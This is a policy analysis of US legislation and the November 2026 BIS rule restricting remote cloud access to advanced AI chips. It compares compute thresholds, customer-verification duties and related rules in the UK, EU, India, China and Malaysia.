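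The House text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from a location other than the item's. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Because the control applies to the chip, a foreign provider such as OVHcloud whose chips were under US jurisdiction could no longer avoid it by keeping Americans out of the sale.

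The House definition includes access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The wording is awkward, but it makes more sense if it is aimed at the provider that grants access rather than the Chinese customer, who would not rent chips through negligence. The existing power over US persons depends on what a provider knows, whereas a negligence standard would let BIS penalise a provider that did not know but should have found out. Criminal cases would still need whatever proof of intent the law already requires.

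The Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act*, S. 3519, is considerably narrower than the House bill of the same title. Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, two from each party, introduced it on 17 December 2025.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, including companies with a parent headquartered there |
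| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Customer's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Fault | Negligence or worse | Not mentioned |
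| Expiry | None | After ten years |

Unlike Jackson's bill, the Senate version covers a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. But it applies only to infrastructure services, a limit IAPS wanted to widen, so it could leave out a managed training service, where the customer uploads data and the provider runs the machines. The Senate bill doesn't mention fault, but that does not necessarily make it more lenient, because BIS can generally impose civil penalties for export violations without proving fault. A careful provider deceived by a Chinese customer might therefore be better off under the House bill.

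The Senate bill also gives examples of serious risk, including training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automates cyberattacks or evades human control by deception. Biden's order used almost the same three dangers to define which models developers had to report. Under S. 3519, however, they matter only when the customer has ties to one of the four countries, so an American company could train the same model without the Act applying. The phrase "has demonstrated" might also cause trouble, since the danger of an untrained model is hard to demonstrate, though the Secretary could perhaps rely on what similar models had done.

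### A power to control access, with no procedure for checking customers

Neither version of the Remote Access Security Act would require a provider to identify its customers, trace their owners, keep records about them or report them to the government. The Act would let BIS write rules, and providers' obligations would not change until BIS issued them. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by a national security advocacy group, therefore overstates the Act's effect when it says that foreign adversaries will no longer be able to reach technology they cannot buy.

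*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre. If the Commerce Department decides that this is a national security risk, it can require a licence. The provider then has to work out whether the customer is Chinese, or has a Chinese parent, to know whether it needs a licence. The Act leaves that step to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or to the provider's own judgment.

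Providers would probably check their customers anyway. Crowell & Moring told companies in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) that they would need closer due diligence, customer verification and records of individual transactions. But a provider that checks customers to avoid a penalty will look for foreign ties and may stop once it has ruled them out. The Act would give it no reason to ask American customers what they are training, and would not require it to tell the government about an American training run of any size.

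To address the burden of such checks, the Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to report within a year on how to maximise privacy and minimise costs for companies seeking licences. Civil-liberties groups and cloud companies had asked for both in 2024, but the report would not limit what BIS could require in the meantime.

### Where the Act stood at the end of 2026

After the House vote, the Act went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, urged senators to pass it, arguing that cloud computing gives "foreign bad actors" access to advanced chips (*Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026).

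When McCormick introduced the Senate bill, he said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advocated passing the Act, apparently because it also thought the law had to change. BIS then issued its November rule before the Act had passed, which leaves doubts about the agency's authority. On 18 November, WilmerHale still described the Act as proposed. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

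### Which case persuaded legislators

SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature before the governor vetoed it, while the Remote Access Security Act has passed one house of Congress. These votes do not quite show that legislators rejected the safety case and accepted the one about China. California's legislators were evidently willing to make cloud companies check American customers, at least as a small part of a larger bill.

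Wiener's later bill, which the governor would sign, left out the customer checks, and nobody seems to have fought hard to keep them. But the argument about foreign access has kept coming back since 2023, in bills with sponsors from both parties. It is also easier to make, because a legislator can say that China should not be able to rent chips it cannot buy, and does not have to explain compute thresholds or take a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. People who worry mainly about catastrophe have adapted to this, as Wiener did when he mentioned geopolitical adversaries.

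That is a problem for Egan and Heim's original proposal, because the more the argument depends on foreign adversaries, the less reason there is to include Americans. The vote of 369 to 22 is good evidence that Congress wants to keep Chinese companies off American chips, but very little evidence of whether the House would vote to make Amazon report what an American developer is training, because the Act did not include that requirement.

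## Whether to observe customers or exclude them: US export rules of 2025 and 2026

A government can use customer checks to learn who is renting large amounts of computing power, or to make providers turn certain customers away. Egan and Heim mostly wanted the information and would have turned away only large-scale users on the Entity List. By January 2026, when the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, Congress was more interested in keeping Chinese companies out.

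A know-your-customer check works better for observing customers than for excluding them. Customers who expect a refusal have good reason to rent through an intermediary, which leaves the wrong name in the provider's records, while those who only have to identify themselves have less to gain from lying. Officials can use export licences for either purpose, by approving most applications and keeping the information in them or by refusing nearly all of them. BIS moved between these approaches in 2025 and 2026, and its November 2026 rule is closer to exclusion, though it is not a ban.

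### Rented chips under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released on 13 January 2025, mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence for most of the world. Buyers in 18 allied countries could have had as many chips as they wanted. BIS would normally have refused exports to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters there. Each remaining country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. (TPP, total processing performance, is the BIS measure of a chip's computing power.)

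Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer. A cloud company with larger plans could apply for a standing authorisation to build data centres abroad. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), an American or allied company could get a single authorisation covering most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

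These conditions mostly concerned where a cloud company put its chips, and the rule dealt with the people renting them mainly by restricting the export of models they trained. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more. This included models trained abroad on controlled American chips. A Chinese company could have rented a cluster in Malaysia or Virginia and trained a frontier model on it, but sending the weights to China would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused.

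The weights control partly fixed a weakness in Heim and Egan's argument for metering, which is that a provider cannot take back a model once the customer has downloaded it. But the control had gaps. Chinese companies could still have trained any model that took fewer than 10^26 operations, and a company that left its model on the foreign servers and used it from China might not have exported the weights. A developer who planned to publish the weights might also have avoided the control, which covered only closed models.

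### From a warning sign to a condition on chip sales

Companies were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. That month, Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce it, and BIS published guidance that dealt with rented chips more directly. Supplying chips or services to an IaaS provider that trains models for companies headquartered in China became a "red flag", a warning sign that a seller must investigate before going ahead. Mondaq reports that the concern was weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A foreign company risked being added to the Entity List if it trained a model that could support such uses for a Chinese company.

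BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review (2026). If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 10-megawatt data centre can run roughly 7,000 of them.

Under this guidance, a supplier had to consider what the model was for, which is the hardest thing for a provider to check. An ordinary Chinese internet company could apparently still rent as much computing power as it liked. National Law Review connects this to a surge in chip imports in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there were supplying computing power to China, although some of the chips had probably gone to China as well.

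In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made customer checks a condition of selling certain chips to China and Macau. It had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for these sales, and it now began to consider them case by case. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

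Formally, this resembles Egan and Heim's proposal, since a Chinese cloud company could serve ordinary customers but would have to refuse those that US rules prohibit, such as organisations on the Entity List. But their proposal relied on American providers, which BIS could inspect and fine. A company in China would have to refuse Chinese military suppliers on behalf of the US government, and American officials would struggle to verify that it had.

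The administration withdrew a draft export rule in March 2026, so companies outside China that rented chips to Chinese customers still had little guidance beyond that issued in May 2025.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments, due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

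The central provision is a new section of the export rules, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of these countries. China is the obvious target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Haiti and Nicaragua. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is restricted too, which closes the gap left by the words "located in" in Representative Jackson's 2023 bill.

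The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese customer without exceeding it. Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system, even if the links are only digital. It is less clear whether separate customers count together. BIS wrote of access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests adding up everything restricted customers rent from one centre, but Katten describes the threshold as an amount supplied to a single company.

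The control also covers computing power that a data centre provides "for" a restricted company through somebody else. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this includes a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A Japanese start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Tokyo and sells access to its chatbot to a Chinese retailer might therefore create a licensing problem for its provider. (The rule calls AI models "SI" models, for "super intelligence", whatever their abilities.)

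The control still applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre later starts renting them to restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, and whoever has the chips needs a licence. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator who had no part in importing them, and that foreign data centres run by American companies get no exception. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about the licence requirement for such transfers.

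Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case, so a licence is possible.

The exception for commercial recommender systems allows restricted companies to use more than 12 million TPP if they use it only to rank or suggest products, services or content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Chinese-owned shopping and video apps with customers abroad would presumably benefit most. A company that also used the chips to train a chatbot would lose the exception, but the supplier would have to rely on the data centre to notice.

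BIS added a separate licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to prohibited users. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. In the first five countries, recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American do not need this licence if the supplier files monthly reports.

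### How much computing power the threshold allows

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 TPP. At 8 bits it runs about twice as fast, but each operation counts half as much, so the result is the same. This avoids the question of how to count lower-precision operations, which the 2023 proposals left open.

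A customer passes the limit of 12 million with 758 H100s, each of which counts for 15,832. With Nvidia's newer chips, it takes only 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review's figures. Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, so five racks exceed the limit.

In a year at 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s perform:

758 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP

That is a tenth of the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 and about half the amount outsiders estimate for GPT-4. At $5 per chip-hour, a year of this computing would cost $33 million. The table compares the threshold with other amounts from the same debate.

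| Amount | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|
| Computing power for restricted companies, November 2026 rule | 758 |
| Yearly sales to one buyer without a licence, AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 |
| Heim and Egan's example of a cluster that reaches 10^26 operations in 60 days | 48,000 |
| Default allocation for a whole country, AI Diffusion Rule | 50,000 |
| Cluster in Executive Order 14110, at 16-bit speed | 100,000 |

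The comparison with the Diffusion Rule is a little unfair, because its exemption covered hardware sales in one year, while the new threshold covers access at any time. Still, a Chinese company will exceed 758 chips long before it can train a frontier model.

A limit on computing speed is much simpler to apply than a limit on total operations, because the provider only has to know how many chips restricted companies can use. It does not have to estimate utilisation, add up months of use or decide which hours went into the final training run. It also does not have to distinguish training from running a finished model, since the same limit applies to both.

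The low number also makes it harder to split a training run. A Chinese developer who wanted the 25,000 H100s in the earlier example could rent 757 each from unconnected data centres, but would need 34 of them, all exchanging updates over long distances. Splitting is more practical for a smaller project. Four data centres could supply about 3,000 chips, enough for 4 × 10^25 operations in a year, and nobody would have to apply for a licence or total the developer's use across the four sites.

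The cases that Reuters found in 2024 include requests both below and above the threshold. Shenzhen University's $28,000 would have rented a server with about 1 percent of the threshold's computing power. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked for 4,000 A100s, which come to about 20 million TPP. A foreign data centre that planned to supply them would need a licence, although the same cluster could have run for years without reaching Heim and Egan's threshold. The export threshold is too low to single out frontier developers, but it suits a control that is also aimed at military uses.

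### How sellers must check the data centre's customers

BIS put much of the burden of finding out who rents the chips on the companies that sell them. Suppliers need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which includes being aware that it is highly probable. To show that it lacks this knowledge, a supplier must get information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give that information to BIS. It must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers.

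If the data centre refuses to provide the information or does not have it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the doubt some other way, get a licence or call off the sale. Under the 2009 opinion on cloud computing, a provider was usually safe if it never asked about its customers. Now a data centre that keeps no customer records may have trouble buying advanced chips.

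Heim and colleagues wanted to use cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries because so few of them could supply the compute for frontier training runs. Chip and server makers are an even smaller group, and they have influence over foreign data centre operators that would ignore a letter from the US government, because those operators need their hardware. But a supplier has most of its influence before the sale. Afterwards it cannot see who logs in. It also has a financial incentive to sell more chips, much as a cloud provider has one to grant access.

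The data centre may also dislike showing its customer list to a supplier that could be selling to its competitors. Web hosts made a similar complaint in 2024 about resellers having to share their lists with larger providers. BIS requires information about the checks and what they found about ownership, so a data centre might be able to give a summary without names. How much detail is "sufficient" will probably depend on how worried the supplier is.

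Holland & Knight thinks the reference to "control" makes the check wider than a search for the ultimate parent company. A Hong Kong fund with a small stake in a start-up and the right to appoint most of its directors might count, although the stake would fall below FinCEN's 25 percent ownership test. A data centre in Thailand may have to learn how to check for control, which a bank would already know how to do.

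### How the rule compares with the researchers' proposals

Early proposals, such as Egan and Heim's, would have started with American providers, but BIS's section 744.24 covers only foreign data centres. According to National Law Review, the section does not apply to chips installed in the United States because they have not been exported. If a Chinese company would trigger a licence requirement by renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, it could still rent them in Virginia without triggering one under this rule.

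The November rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which would have affected a customer in Virginia who trained a sufficiently large model. BIS proposed checks on foreign customers of American data centres in 2024 but has not finalised them. A binding US rule therefore requires sellers to investigate customers in Johor, while American cloud companies have no general duty to verify the customers they serve at home.

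One argument for starting abroad is that American data centres are subject to American courts, and officials can intervene quickly if they learn of a dangerous project in one. The operators of a Malaysian data centre might be unwilling to help. However, officials can intervene in American data centres only if they know about the customer, and the November rule does not require those data centres to tell them.

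In 2023, CSET found that a foreign provider could avoid a control based on US persons by keeping Americans out of the sale. Section 744.24 corrects this problem by basing the control on the chip, regardless of the sales team's nationality.

The rule is less useful for observing customers. BIS will learn about restricted companies from licence applications, reports on recommender systems and records it requests from suppliers. The monthly reports on American companies in the five countries will show where chips go, in what quantity and to which end users, but they are not lists of cloud customers. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s need not appear in any routine report, though the regional totals that Heim and Egan wanted Commerce to collect would have included it.

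Licences could provide some of the missing information. The rule's text allows BIS to approve a data centre's application on condition that the data centre reports what its Chinese customers are using, which would be fairly close to what Egan and Heim proposed, at a much lower threshold. The text also allows BIS to refuse most applications, but Chinese customers would then probably switch to chips that US rules do not cover, or split their orders to stay below the limit.

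### Whether BIS had the power to issue it

BIS said in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export, but it issued the November rule without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. The parts rest on different claims, some much stronger than others.

The rule is strongest where it requires licences for new shipments. BIS has long controlled exports according to what the recipient will do with them, and a chip shipped to Malaysia is plainly an export. The 2009 opinion was about the service a provider sells to its customers, so BIS can still ask what a buyer intends to do with hardware. According to Legal 500, the rule narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026)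 reports that BIS called the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

For chips that are already abroad, BIS relies on its existing definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change in how someone uses an item. If a data centre that used to serve banks in Jakarta starts serving a Chinese AI company, BIS can say that the end use has changed. But the data centre still owns and runs the same machines, and only its customers have changed, so in practice BIS would be regulating a foreign company's sale of a service.

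BIS's position is weaker still if the data centre was already serving Chinese customers on 19 November. The data centre has changed nothing, so it is hard to identify a transfer that BIS could license. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. Morrison Foerster says a data centre that fails to get the licence may "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would apply to new chips, which BIS clearly can control, and the threat of them may be enough to make a company apply if it expects to replace its hardware every few years.

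BIS now says that an October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another D:5 country has always covered chips for a data centre where such an entity was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. Most companies seem to have read the control as covering only chips that such an entity would buy or receive. BIS advises companies that exported chips for such data centres to report themselves.

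This older control has no 12 million TPP threshold, so it can cover a small data centre that the new one does not cover. The examples below assume a single Chinese customer.

| Data centre | Chips the customer rents | New test: more than 12 million TPP | Older test: more than 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s in France | 1,000 | Licence needed | Not met |
| 1,000 H100s in France | 600 | Not met | Licence needed |
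| 10,000 H100s in France | 700 | Not met | Not met |
| 10,000 H100s in Virginia | 8,000 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review openly mocks the idea that a ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing. The record gives companies a good defence, because BIS had several occasions to say that renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company was already illegal, and did not. In October 2023, the month it introduced the control, BIS asked the public how it should respond to remote access. A year later Commerce was still talking about strengthening its controls on the practice, and in May 2025 BIS issued only a warning sign.

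The new reading can still be useful to BIS, because few companies will want to challenge it. A chip supplier needs BIS's goodwill for its next licence. US law also exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency rules, so a company might have to wait until BIS penalised it before it could contest the reading. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's authority in future, but it is unlikely to settle what the 2023 wording meant.

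### Who wrote the rule, and the first reactions

In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, much of the rule's effect will depend on how willing BIS is to enforce it, since BIS will decide on the licences.

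Most of the detailed early commentary came from law firms advising the companies affected. Katten told data centres in allied countries that they could still buy American chips but should immediately review their customers for Chinese ownership. Morrison Foerster expected the threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centres to be key issues in industry comments. Holland & Knight warned of immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, because another part of the rule restricts which designers can have advanced chips made without a licence.

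Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. When it decides on licences for chips going to the five newly controlled countries, it will also consider how well each country enforces export controls and how closely that country works with BIS. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reported. Those figures would help show where chips are, but the rule also depends on knowing who is renting them.

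## Whether one country can act alone: the United Kingdom, the European Union and Asia

The November 2026 rule covers data centres in countries that had no say in writing it, and it will work much better if their governments help. Egan and Heim expected that the United States could begin alone because it dominated cloud computing, while cloud companies warned that customers would leave. They disagreed mostly about timing, since Egan and Heim also wanted allies to adopt similar rules eventually.

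A customer who wants to avoid an American check needs a country with enough chips and an easier sign-up. Britain and the European Union have no customer checks aimed at AI compute. On paper, India and China already require more from cloud customers than the United States does.

### The British proposal and the government's answer

In March 2023 an independent panel published a review of Britain's computing needs, which the government had commissioned the year before. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues, argued that the panel had overlooked the dangers of frontier AI, giving them a short paragraph and no recommendations. Two of the five, including Heim, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but the centre says on its website that the response does not represent its views.

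The researchers wanted compute providers to run KYC checks on customers using very large amounts of compute for AI development. A provider might check these customers against blacklists or investigate whether its chips would help someone abuse human rights. The researchers expected the checks to affect only a handful of customers, but did not propose a threshold or list what the provider should ask. They also suggested that developers report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps starting with a voluntary pilot.

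Another suggestion needed no new law. The government could restrict large allocations on the AI Research Resource, its planned public computing service for researchers, to users who showed they would use the computing power responsibly or accepted outside scrutiny. But this would have covered very little frontier training. Isambard-AI, the service's largest early machine, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips comparable to H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole machine would need about 18 months to perform 10^26 operations.

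A minister told Parliament that the UK government would respond to its *Independent Review of the Future of Compute* (2022) after the review was published (Parallel Parliament). The government's main response was to commit £900 million to a very large supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, according to a later ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024). The review's official page lists no written response, and there appears to be no direct reply to the five researchers.

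The closest thing to an answer is the UK government's white paper on AI regulation, published the same month as the review. It suggested monitoring the compute used to train large language models, possibly with compulsory reports on models above a certain size. It gave much the same reason as Whittlestone and colleagues, that compute is easier to assess and govern than data or talent. However, it called specific action on these models "premature" and only asked the public whether measuring compute might be useful. Developers could make the suggested reports without any cloud company checking its customers.

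A year later, the UK government's reply to that consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, said that work on legal responsibility for AI "may eventually need to consider" cloud hosting providers. The government expected every country to want binding rules on the most capable systems in time, but its own plans were about developers, and it promised not to "rush to regulate".

No later British policy seems to have taken up the 2023 proposal for compute providers. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025 is a plan to build more capacity. In September 2026, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such powers could lead to identity checks, since a company can hardly restrict access without knowing who is asking, but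 they would apply to AI systems and not necessarily to rented chips.

### What European law asks of developers and cloud companies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that it will. The Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also addresses model developers. Neither the Act nor the code requires compute providers to verify their customers or report those customers' training runs, so the Commission has no routine second source for checking what a developer tells it.

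The EU AI Act's duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever it was trained, so a developer can't avoid them by renting chips in another country, as it could with one country's checks on cloud providers. One government can enforce such a rule alone if its market is valuable enough. Checks on cloud providers could still find developers who never offer their model in Europe or who haven't disclosed that they are training one.

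The idea of making web hosts identify business customers came up in Europe before the debate about AI compute. While the EU was drafting its Digital Services Act, a coalition of brand owners and copyright holders campaigned for "know your business customer" checks at all online intermediaries, including hosting companies, to find sellers of counterfeits and pirated material. The final Act, adopted in 2022, requires only online marketplaces to make these checks. For AI compute, the suggestions have come from proposals for wider systems. Egan and Heim, for example, hoped the United States would bring Europe into its scheme, and Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global regime.

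On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law specifically about cloud computing and AI, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It has four stated aims: more computing capacity, better conditions for building data centres, control over European data and services, and a more resilient supply of cloud services, particularly for public bodies. None of these aims is to identify who rents the chips. The proposal would create a system for grading cloud providers by how independent they are of foreign control. Public bodies would learn more about their providers from these grades, but providers would not learn more about their customers, as they would under KYC. The law is still a proposal, and European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, notes that some interested parties, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

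According to the European Commission, three non-European companies control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. These figures cover cloud services in general, so the shares for AI chips may differ, but they suggest that an American rule alone could reach most European customers if it applied to the companies' European subsidiaries. The 2024 proposal did not apply to those subsidiaries.

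But the Commission also cites foreign laws that force providers to hand over data as a reason to reduce this dependence, and an American duty to report European customers would add to that concern. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) think the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up European alternatives. If they are right, American companies will probably keep their position for some time.

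### Identity rules in India and China

India introduced customer checks for cloud providers 18 months before Egan and Heim's paper, to help investigate cyberattacks. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, issued directions on 28 April 2022 to data centres, cloud providers and companies that sell virtual private servers or VPNs. They must keep certain records for at least five years after a customer leaves:

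- the customer's name, address and contact numbers, which the provider must validate;
- the dates of the rental and the internet addresses the customer received;
- the email address, internet address and time of registration;
- the customer's purpose in hiring the service;
- the customer's "ownership pattern".

The 2021 US order did not require providers to collect a customer's purpose or the names of its owners. India's rule also covers both domestic and foreign customers and has no compute threshold. Providers keep the records and must produce information when CERT-In orders them to, but they do not have to report large training runs.

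CSET warned in 2024 that a Chinese developer turned away by Amazon could rent from Yotta in India. But the developer would have had to tell Yotta who owned it and what it wanted the chips for, which no American law required Amazon to ask. The Indian authorities could obtain Yotta's records but have no duty to share them with the US government, and the developer's statement of ownership would be of little use unless someone checked it.

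The Indian directions also led to probably the clearest case of a cloud identity rule driving business abroad. In 2022 ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India to avoid collecting the data. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian internet addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain. This supports the industry's warning, but VPN companies are an extreme case. They sell privacy, and they can move far more easily than frontier developers because they can rent ordinary servers almost anywhere in a few days.

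China's rules are simpler and cover more of the internet. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing internet access and several other services. A law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, names cloud services and server hosting. A provider must refuse any customer who does not give a real identity.

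American web hosts argued in 2024 that checking every account would be enormously expensive. China's experience suggests that such checks can become routine, but Chinese providers can use national identity numbers and phone numbers already tied to a person, and the United States has no equivalent system. China's real-name rules also make it easier for the authorities to find people who post material the government dislikes, and American civil-liberties groups fear a similar result.

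### Malaysia's plan for chip imports and electricity

Malaysia became a major location for Chinese computing at a time when, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, companies could import AI chips without a licence and data centres did not have to name their end users. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. Much of that is presumably for shopping, video and other ordinary services. But 758 H100s, which exceed the limit in the US rule, need only about one megawatt, so even a tiny share of that capacity could require a licence if it holds advanced chips.

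Nvidia required its cloud partners to provide some KYC information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, The Straits Times reported. That limit is just under 50 percent, the level at which, by BIS's reading, an older chip control has applied to data centres since 2023. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips leaving the country. These permits can help against smuggling, but they do not cover Chinese companies that rent computing power remotely, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

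On 12 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, announced a plan to make data centres disclose more. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) described the government as "considering" a law. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relays a firmer account from Bernama, the national news agency. Data centres would have to disclose their operators, the large cloud companies behind them, their locations, their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later sent them abroad.

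The government could compare imports with electricity use, since a building that has supposedly received thousands of chips but uses little power looks suspicious. The comparison cannot show exactly how many chips are there. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, that actual consumption varies, and that other equipment in the building also uses power. Ten megawatts could supply about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s if nothing else drew power, and the B200s would have about 60 percent more total computing power by the BIS measure. To confirm the number, officials would need to inspect the chips or track them individually.

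Later that month, Johari said the disclosure duty will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). A data centre that used only Chinese-made chips might therefore have nothing to declare, even if it trained a frontier model. His ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, though it planned to collect customer information under the new requirements. The government expects to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027.

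Collecting those names may be difficult. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that companies that rent only space and power to tenants who install their own machines may not know who ultimately uses the chips. A disclosure law would have to make those tenants report as well, or it would leave the same gap that resellers created in the American proposals.

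Malaysia moved faster once the United States named particular companies. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating allegations that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, while Megaspeed said it took its export control obligations extremely seriously. On 12 November, Johari said he could not see what law he would use to investigate a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix, if it was using its chips in its own data centres. On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia then arranged for its investment agency to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or otherwise serve the seven, as The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports.

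That has no compute threshold, so it goes further than Egan and Heim's proposed ban on serving organisations on the Entity List. The penalty a data centre would face for ignoring the notice is unclear. Malaysia also has a strong reason to cooperate, because the US rule requires licences for most advanced chip shipments to it and four other countries.

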